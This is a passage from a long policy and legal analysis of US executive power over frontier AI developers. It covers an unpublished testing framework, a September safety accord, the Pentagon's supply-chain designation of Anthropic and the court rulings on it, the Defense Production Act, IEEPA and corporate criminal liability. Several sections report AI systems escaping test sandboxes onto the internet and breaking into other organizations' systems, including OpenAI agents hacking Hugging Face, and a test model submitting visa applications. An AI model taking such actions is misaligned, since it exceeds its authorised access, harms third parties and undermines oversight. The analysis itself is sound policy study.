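The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. On September 9, a coalition of advocacy groups urged Trump to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Several senators also wrote to ask for information.

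The most specific public description comes from Alex Goryachev's personal blog, so it deserves limited weight. Goryachev lists Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as participants and describes testing up to 30 days before public release. He also writes that the companies obtained protection for their intellectual property and a role in setting the threshold for covered models. Most of this could be inferred from the order itself, but the companies' role in setting the threshold could not. If he is right about that role, the companies help decide which of their own models the government reviews.

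The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had already lost access to Anthropic's models once because of a decision in Washington.

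There is a decent case for keeping the tests secret. A published hacking benchmark would show foreign governments what the NSA considers dangerous, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. But the government could publish the procedure, including who applies, how long officials have to respond and what happens if they object, without revealing the test questions. Currently, a small developer cannot tell whether officials are treating it the same way as OpenAI.

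### How GPT-5.6 came out in stages

OpenAI planned to launch its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on June 26, but instead gave them to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. The company had already shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities, and had told them which partners would take part. Altman, its chief executive, called the change "bad news" in a post and said the company was working with the government to make the models generally available as fast as it could. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI, Altman and Axios.

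No law required OpenAI to ask for approval, and the voluntary framework, which the agencies had until August 1 to design, did not exist yet. Without a written procedure, officials asked the company to delay a product, it agreed, and 12 days later they told it to go ahead.

OpenAI's motives are harder to establish. Staged releases were already normal for models with strong hacking skills, and Anthropic had chosen to restrict Mythos on its own. A company might reasonably agree to a short delay because it thinks the government has a point. But Altman's post makes clear that OpenAI had intended an open launch and changed its plans because of the government's request. That request came exactly two weeks after Commerce had forced Anthropic to take two models offline, and both were still unavailable to the public, so OpenAI could see the risk of refusing.

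### Is this licensing by another name?

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though he concedes that no single step does. He says the government now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He sees the export order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to everyone else.

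Conner worries most about abuse. With no public rules, the administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. It could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, and Conner presents no evidence that either has happened. But without published rules, it would be hard for outsiders to find out.

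Some conservatives object too. The Blaze called the order an example of "The regulation that will not say its name" and asked how much technical judgment a republic should hand to its security agencies.

The newsletter post *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains how the process could become compulsory even without threats. The benchmark is classified, so a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by approaching the government. Officials also help choose the trusted partners, which makes taking part a commercial advantage. If a bank or a utility can get a rival's model early with government approval, a developer that stayed out is at a disadvantage. The post also considers the possibility that the framework becomes irrelevant because nothing forces anyone to use it.

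The administration's simplest reply is Section 3(c), in which Trump expressly denied creating a licensing requirement. The June 12 export letter is legally compatible with that disclaimer, although Conner sees it as a stark contradiction. The disclaimer covers only what Section 3 authorizes, while Lutnick relied on export law, and Section 5 preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws. This also makes the disclaimer much less reassuring, since it doesn't stop an agency from using a different law to the same effect.

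A better reply is that the threat calls for quick and flexible review. Models that find software flaws faster than people can fix them are dangerous mainly in the weeks before defenders catch up, and early access helps hospitals, banks and utilities catch up sooner. Congress would need months or years to write a licensing law, and any technical threshold in it might be out of date when it took effect. A White House spokeswoman called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", and BGR called a voluntary framework a workable starting point, though it noted that some would dislike the 30-day window. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order when Trump issued it, according to Fortune (2026), but that was ten days before the letter to Anthropic, so their approval is weak evidence of how they viewed the process afterward.

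Speed is a good reason to let officials act before Congress has settled every detail, but a weaker reason to leave companies without written criteria or a way to appeal. Conner accepts much of the security argument. He thinks the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. He and the order's defenders disagree more about whether the government should have to follow public rules when it holds up a model than about whether it should ever hold one up.

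"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of what happened in June 2026, though the public evidence comes from two companies in a single month. In one respect the process was worse than ordinary licensing, because OpenAI had none of the usual assurances. An applicant for an ordinary license, such as a drug company, knows the criteria, usually gets reasons for a refusal and can go to court.

### What happens to a company that refuses?

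The order instructs federal agencies and places no duty on developers. If a developer did not tell the government before releasing a model that hacks better than Mythos 5, prosecutors could not charge the company with violating the order, and no judge could make it comply. The Next Web correctly reported that companies can decline to take part without penalty, at least as far as the order goes.

The company could still lose its say over trusted partners and some of the government's goodwill. But the serious risk is another export-control letter, which Commerce's Jeffrey Kessler hinted at in his July testimony to the House. Such a letter needs a national security reason, and the refusal wouldn't itself be a legal ground for one. It would make a reason easier to give, though, because officials could argue that they can't rule out an unacceptable risk when the company won't let them examine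 the model.

Section 3(c) would help the company little in court. The order includes the standard clause that it creates no right enforceable against the United States, and Trump could revoke Section 3(c) at any time. The company would have to challenge the export letter itself, using the limited arguments that export law allows.

A developer's best constitutional argument might be about free speech. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not threaten to use their regulatory powers to coerce private parties into suppressing speech the officials dislike. A developer could argue that Kessler's remark was such a threat. To win, it would first have to persuade a court that releasing a model counts as speech, which is unsettled. It would also have to show that the government was concerned with what the model expresses, which would be hard to show if the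 concern was hacking ability. The argument would be much stronger if officials asked for changes to the political views a model expresses in return for clearance.

In practice, refusal could be very expensive for a company with many foreign users or employees, but much less so for one that sells only to verified Americans.

### The accord of September 29

The second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, covers more dangers than the first but gives the government less to do. Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it. The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures.

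Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's "four layers" of controls. First, each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The monitoring should cover risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons, and the company should also make sure that its models don't break into other systems on their own. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently. Fourth, a committee of the board receives everyone's reports and sees that problems get fixed.

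The concern about models breaking into systems came from recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar cases. The June order barely addresses this problem because it is about outsiders using a model to attack someone.

On paper, the accord therefore fits the dangers Amodei had raised better. But the companies do the checking themselves or pay for it. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that they remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). Auditors need a standard to test a company against, and on September 29 there was no common one. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to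 develop standards.

Amodei, who had signed the accord, called it only "a start", while Sacks said that, thanks to Trump, the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also described it as a start.

### The task force and its deadlines

On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's approach. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary.

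The task force's first action, taken before its first official meeting, was to tell AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior by their products. It did this after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force's leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But a task force's announcement can't create a legal duty to report.

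The group formally met on October 15 and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers and put Michael in charge of building a system for companies to warn the government of hacks and jailbreaks. It did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

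The accord originally had no deadlines, but the six companies agreed to some on December 3, after a meeting with the task force. (The White House now lists SpaceX, which owns xAI, as the sixth.) By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then.

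The deadlines make the accord easier to check, because a reporter can ask on January 1 whether Meta has hired an auditor. But meeting them would show little about the quality of the audits. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline before an auditor has examined any of its models. It is also a little odd that the companies must hire auditors a month before the internal standards are due.

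### Who could enforce these promises?

The government almost certainly could not sue a company for breaking the accord. A contract normally requires each side to give something in exchange, and the government promised the companies nothing. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the accord sets no consequences for a company that ignores it. If a company dismissed its auditor, the accord would give the task force no remedy except to complain.

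Some of the promises could be enforced indirectly. If a company tells customers or investors that an independent auditor has approved its controls when none has, it may be liable for deception. But that liability would be for the false statement, so a company that openly abandoned its promise would avoid it.

The promised board committee may help shareholders hold directors responsible for safety. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignore warnings of serious wrongdoing. These cases are hard to win, partly because directors can often say that nobody told them. Members of a committee that regularly receives safety reports would find that harder to say. But such lawsuits mainly protect the company and its investors, so they are an imperfect way to protect everyone else.

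Anthropic's promises to Commerce in June are different, because Lutnick reserved the right to restore the license requirement if the company fell short. He might lose in court if someone challenged the requirement, but he could restore it the same day. Companies may also have signed binding agreements under the secret framework, for example on confidentiality, but nobody can judge that without seeing the text.

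### What the accord does to Trump's claim

Trump signed the accord 15 days after writing that the government already had tremendous power over AI companies. His defenders could say that this power persuaded six rival companies to take part. That is probably partly true, especially for Anthropic and OpenAI after their experiences in June. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump said of frontier models at the press briefing that when people don't use them for good, "I believe we are going to nab them". He listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could act. This was more specific than anything in his September 14 posts, but he was talking about catching wrongdoers after the fact, and the CIA has no law enforcement powers.

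The accord's content is harder to reconcile with Trump's claim. Its signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations, which would be unnecessary if existing law already required them. No federal statute generally requires AI developers to hire an outside safety auditor or monitor a model's alignment during training, and Trump didn't suggest otherwise. He asked for these measures because he had no clear power to order them. Independent evaluation, one of the measures, was also the first step in the Amodei essay that provoked his posts.

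So the accord weakens the claim as it applies to safety before release, but it doesn't show that the government lacks power over AI companies in general. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. That would fall mostly to Congress, because an executive order alone cannot create a general duty to hire auditors.

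## What can the government do with its military, purchasing and emergency powers?

Trump's boast about stopping Amodei may also have referred to the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label draws on a purchasing power that lets the government refuse a supplier and make its contractors do the same. Presidents can also use two broader laws, the Defense Production Act of 1950 and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, to direct private companies for national defense or in a declared emergency. Congress wrote these laws for wars, shortages and foreign threats. They give officials some drastic options against an AI company, but mostly for purposes other than protecting the public from a dangerous model.

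### The contract dispute

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for offensive hacking and for analyzing foreign intelligence, among other things. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision.

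In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance laws had not anticipated what AI can do. The Pentagon considered the limits unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered both subjects, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

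Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He wrote that there would be "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* that neither man cited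 any legal authority.

Trump had already claimed criminal power over an AI company in February, and he named no law then or in his September post. It is hard to see which crime he had in mind in February, because a supplier doesn't commit one by being unhelpful to a departing customer unless the government has first given it a binding order.

### Two laws on supply-chain risk

Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3, using two similar-sounding statutes. The older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, came out of Congress's concern in 2010 that a global technology industry had left the military open to attack through the equipment it buys. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". The newer one, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its wording is broader,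 and other agencies can also use it.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology |
| What officials can do | Exclude the supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems | Bar the supplier from an agency's contracts and subcontracts |
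| Where a company can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Latest ruling on Anthropic | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Lawful (September 25, 2026) |

Both laws require the official to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Section 4713 also normally gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond before it is excluded. Hegseth skipped that step by declaring the matter urgent, which the law allows.

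Anthropic filed cases in two courts on March 9. It had to sue in both because Congress set up different routes of review, as Mayer Brown explained that month.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic won first in San Francisco, where Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26. This is a temporary order for which a company must show that it is likely to win. She found that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in the press and called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay. The two sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

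In Washington, the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered Anthropic's case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. (The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) The judges did not decide whether the designation was lawful, but they put the case on a fast schedule. In early June, the Pentagon told the court that it had reconsidered the designation and upheld it, according to Miller (2026), *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

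Lin gave her final judgment on August 27. Gellis and Masnick report in *supply chain risk* that she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim and granted a permanent injunction. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it could do neither. Once the military has installed a version of Claude, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

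By the end of the case, the government had fallen back on arguing that Anthropic might hide something in a future version of Claude. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings people can't fully inspect, so its only remaining claim was that it did not trust the company.

Less than a month later, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes his main point about the statute, that its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A supplier can therefore "manipulate" a product even with good intentions.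 Evidence that Anthropic has no remote off switch did not persuade Katsas, because the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude and Anthropic will shape each of them through training.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She noted that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list of verbs that includes "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant to cover deliberate and deceptive acts, not a contractor that was open about its restrictions. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

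The majority has a decent textual argument. Congress had the older law as a model when it wrote the 2018 one, and it replaced "an adversary" with "any person". But the majority's reading is awkward because every AI developer trains restrictions into its models, and so every developer could meet the definition. At the argument in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description also fits OpenAI's and Google's models. Companies would then be protected mainly by the requirement that no less intrusive measure be available, and the majority let Hegseth make a "clean break" without examining each use of Claude.

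Some of the evidence was also weaker than the majority suggested. One refusal the government relied on happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The military had its own version with fewer restrictions.

The technology trade association CCIA objected in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a risk. Frazier (2026) argued in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary while the record of Congress's deliberations pointed to a different kind of threat. On October 13, Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. They had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that they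 would probably agree. Morse noted that in three major cases since 2018, the court had reversed earlier rulings that favored the executive branch.

For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's judgment still protects Anthropic from Trump's ban at other agencies and from Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all ties with the company. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her reading of the older statute, so both rulings can stand on that point.

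### Why the label is not a safety rule

A supply-chain designation concerns what the government buys. Officials can use it to keep a product out of government systems that the product threatens. Anthropic went on selling Claude to everyone else, and released Fable 5 to the public in June while the designation under section 4713 was in force. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the Pentagon could stop buying it, but that person could still use it.

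The government used this power against Anthropic's restrictions on the use of its model. If Trump was thinking of the designation on September 14, the "bad" thing he stopped was the company's refusal to let the military use the model for two purposes. There is a reasonable argument that elected officials should decide such questions, but it doesn't show that the government can protect the public from AI.

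The power can still hurt a company badly. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. The Pentagon could have taken the milder step of letting the contract end, and Amodei had offered to help it switch suppliers. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* pointed out that the Pentagon instead used a rarely invoked statute.

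The government could also use its purchasing to promote safety, by requiring AI contractors to undergo outside audits or promptly report dangerous behavior. Presidents have long set conditions for contractors, though courts blocked Joe Biden's attempt to require vaccinations for contractors' employees. In July 2025 Trump set conditions for AI purchases when he ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. But a developer that earns nearly all its money elsewhere could avoid such conditions by declining federal contracts.

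### The Defense Production Act

Section 101 of the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War, lets the president require a company to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defense and fill them before its other orders. He can do this even if the company is unwilling, provided it is capable of the work. In 2020 Trump used the act to order General Motors to make ventilators. The act's definition of "national defense" includes protecting critical infrastructure, so a president could plausibly use it to obtain AI that defends banks or power grids against hackers.

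The order Hegseth threatened in February would have been unusual. An order for more Claude on Anthropic's normal terms would probably have been valid, but he wanted Claude on terms that the company refused to offer. The Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for an item the supplier doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were such terms. The government could have replied that the restrictions were only contract wording, and that the military would get the same model with or without them.

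The government would have had a harder time demanding that Anthropic retrain Claude to do things it currently refuses to do, because that would be a new product. Anthropic would also have objected on free-speech grounds to an order to rewrite the values it trains into the model, and no court has decided how far such an objection goes.

Hegseth never carried out the threat, but it hurt the government in court. Lin thought it inconsistent to treat a company as essential to national security one week and as a potential saboteur the next. The two positions are compatible, since an army can depend on a supplier it distrusts, but it is difficult to explain why anyone would force a suspected saboteur to deliver more of its product.

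Willfully violating a priority order is a crime, so the act slightly supports Trump's use of the word "CRIMINAL". The maximum penalty in the act itself is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, which would worry an executive more than a company.

Priority orders make companies supply more, so a president who wanted to slow AI down would do better with another part of section 101, which lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. In theory, he could direct advanced chips or data-center capacity to defense work and leave less for training new models, though no president has tried this. To control a civilian market this way, he would have to find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government can't meet defense needs without seriously disrupting the market. He might be able to show this for AI chips. But if his real aim was to slow AI development,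 a court would probably see that he was using a law about shortages for another purpose.

### The power to demand information

Section 705 is the part of the Defense Production Act that the government has used on AI developers. It lets the president demand reports and records needed to administer the act. Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI relied on the act to require companies to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. No publicly known model had used that many at the time. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

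The companies had to describe how they protected the model's weights from theft and hand over the results of safety tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. Commerce began collecting reports in early 2024 and proposed a rule that September to make them quarterly. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before Commerce had finished the rule.

This was probably the closest the federal government has come to compulsory safety reporting for frontier models. It gave officials no power to stop a release and did not require companies to run any particular test. Critics also argued that Congress had meant section 705 for studying weaknesses in defense industries, not for supervising a new technology. Even so, the order produced information that companies can choose whether to share under Trump's voluntary framework. Trump could bring the requirement back with a new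 order, as long as section 705 is in force.

Most of the act is temporary, including sections 101 and 705. When Hegseth made his threat, they were due to expire on September 30, 2026, so the government can issue new demands under them today only if Congress has renewed them. If they lapsed, the military could still turn to older laws, though these would be a poor substitute for section 705. When the act lapsed around the time of the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush used older laws, including the Selective Service Act, to give military orders priority.

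### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

Most American economic sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). A president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. People who willfully violate his orders face up to 20 years in prison.

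A president can easily declare a national emergency. Presidents have declared dozens, courts rarely question them, and Congress can end one only by passing a law that the president signs or by overriding his veto.

The requirement of a foreign interest is a bigger obstacle. IEEPA is quite well suited to banning service to customers in a hostile country, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, as the Harvard Law Review essay on the June export letter notes. It is poorly suited to restricting what an American company offers to Americans. Foreign investors own shares in some leading AI companies, and the government reads "any interest" broadly, so its lawyers might argue that those shares are enough. But that argument would put almost every large American company under the president's emergency powers, so a judge would have good reason to reject it.

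So far, the government has used IEEPA on AI mainly to regulate activities around the industry, such as investment and cloud computing. IEEPA is the original basis for rules that restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies. In January 2024, Commerce also proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report any who train large models that hackers could use. It had not finished that rule when Biden left office.

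The Harvard essay finds IEEPA an "even shakier" basis than export law for the June order against Anthropic. The most relevant existing emergency, declared in 2019, concerns foreign adversaries exploiting technology that Americans use. It was designed for imports, such as software from a hostile country, but Anthropic's models were being exported. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of Commerce's private letter to a single company. A president could fix the mismatch with the 2019 emergency by declaring a new one about AI.

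### The exemption for information

A new emergency also wouldn't remove the limit set by the Berman Amendment, which Congress added in 1988 and later broadened. It bars a president from using IEEPA to restrict the import or export of "informational materials", such as books, films and news reports. Two federal judges relied partly on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Congress passed a separate law aimed at the app in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it.

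A chatbot's replies are mostly text, so they look a lot like informational materials. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the June order, argued that the exemption protected both the models and their answers. That seems right for an essay or a contract, but it is less clear for a model's weights, which work more like a machine than a book. The exemption also excludes some material whose export other laws already control, so it might not protect instructions for a weapon. A president could probably use IEEPA against narrow categories of dangerous output, but would struggle to justify cutting off a general-purpose model.

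### What *Learning Resources* changed

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. Trump had used the act's permission to "regulate" importation to impose tariffs on goods from most of the world. The Court held 6–3 that this permission does not include tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the power to tax belongs to Congress, and that no earlier president had found a tariff power in the act. He and two other justices also applied the major questions doctrine, under which a president needs clear permission from Congress to claim a power of vast economic and political importance. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to rule out tariffs.

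The decision leaves in place the president's core power under IEEPA to prohibit transactions, so it would be unlikely to threaten a ban on providing AI models to Russia or Iran. It does rule out using IEEPA to charge a duty on foreign AI services.

A general licensing system for AI developers would be harder to defend in court. Like the tariffs, it would depend on reading a large new power into the general verb "regulate". Three justices would probably want clearer authorization from Congress, and the three who relied on ordinary statutory interpretation might well agree with them. The same reasoning could also weaken the case for an ambitious use of the Defense Production Act, although the Court has sometimes deferred more to presidents on national security.

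### Do these powers invite punishment of disfavored companies?

The three powers share a weakness, which is that an official can use them quickly on the basis of a broad finding about national security that courts are reluctant to second-guess. The Center for American Progress argues that this is dangerous when an administration has a long record of going after its opponents. It also notes that OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic for trying to negotiate one.

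Lin found evidence of punishment in the government's documents. Michael wrote that the risk from Anthropic had grown partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. The two restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

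Katsas read the same events differently, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The Pentagon had hired Anthropic even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. It kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. It acted only when Anthropic turned down a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. Katsas concluded that the refusal, rather than the speech, had caused the exclusion.

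The scope of the government's response is better evidence of whether it retaliated than the timing, because Amodei's statement of February 26 was both a refusal and a public criticism. A failed negotiation explains why the Pentagon would stop relying on Claude, but not why the federal housing finance regulator had to stop too, or why an aircraft manufacturer shouldn't use Claude for its payroll. Those wider measures look like punishment, and the D.C. Circuit did not have to rule on them. The courts disagree about the March 3 designation itself. Whether that was retaliation is a closer question, since Michael gave both the contract terms and the publicity as reasons.

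The government's supporters reply that nobody stopped Anthropic from speaking. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, that "a company may criticize the government and decline its business." On this view, though, a supplier of essential technology cannot keep control over lawful military operations. The administration's later behavior gives the reply some support. When other AI leaders backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, Trump answered with angry posts but then signed an accord with their companies and Anthropic.

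This is a good reply on who should control military operations, but it offers other companies little reassurance. At a hearing before Lin, the government's lawyer would not say whether canceling a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. After the June export letter, Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and that Hegseth had celebrated the letter as proof that he was right to expel Anthropic. Hegseth didn't write the letter, so his satisfaction doesn't prove that Commerce shared his motive, but it strengthens the suspicion that it did.

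Amodei wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model, but in an essay published days before the June letter, he asked for that power to come with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that the measures against Anthropic threatened to discourage professional debate about AI's risks. If they are right, the government may hear less about dangerous models from the people most likely to notice them first.

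## Could federal prosecutors charge an AI company with a crime?

Trump listed criminal power first in his September 14 post, but neither the export order nor the Pentagon's designation led to a criminal charge against Anthropic. Attorney General Todd Blanche told reporters the next day, "As far as AI is concerned, there's a lot of criminal laws," and promised to investigate anyone associated with AI who broke one. He named no particular law and said he did not believe the Justice Department's role was to regulate AI, according to Reuters' *Attorney General Blanche says DOJ would probe AI-related violations* (2026).

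Blanche is right that many criminal laws could apply to AI companies. Prosecutors could probably convict a company if an employee lied to investors on its behalf or knowingly served a terrorist group. It would be much harder if the company's AI agents did something criminal without anyone telling them to, as happened in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### How a company commits a crime

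A company has no mind of its own, so the law treats its employees' intent as the company's. The Supreme Court approved this in 1909, in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States*. A manager at the railroad had paid a sugar refiner illegal rebates on its shipping charges. The railroad objected that a fine would punish its innocent shareholders. The Court upheld the conviction because companies did most of the country's business, and Congress would have little control over them if they were immune from prosecution.

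Courts have since applied the rule broadly. A company is guilty if an employee or other agent commits a crime in the course of his work and at least partly for the company's benefit. The employee can be junior, and a policy against the conduct is no defense. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld Hilton Hotels' conviction even though the purchasing agent responsible had ignored his instructions.

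But prosecutors have to find an employee who committed the crime, usually with the necessary mens rea, or guilty state of mind. People act intentionally when they mean to cause a result, and knowingly when they are aware of what they are doing. They are reckless if they are aware of a serious risk and take it without good reason. Someone who never noticed the risk is at most negligent, which is rarely enough for a federal crime.

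An AI agent fits this scheme badly because, in law, an agent is a person or organization that acts for another. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. An AI agent's reasoning therefore can't be used to prove the company's intent, even if it looks incriminating. During the July attack, one of OpenAI's agents reasoned, "This is arguably unauthorized." If an engineer had written that in an email and carried on, prosecutors would have strong evidence of intent.

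Someone could argue that courts should extend the 1909 rule to AI agents, because companies are giving them work that employees used to do and might escape responsibility for a growing share of it. The Court accepted similar reasoning about railroads. But a judge would be wary of extending a criminal rule from people to software, because defendants are entitled to fair warning of what is a crime, so it would be safer for Congress to make the change.

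### What happened at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its commercial products have, in a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The models had instructions to hack, but not to leave the test or break into another company's servers, according to the public broadcaster KQED. They were on the internet by July 9 and broke into Hugging Face on the weekend of July 11.

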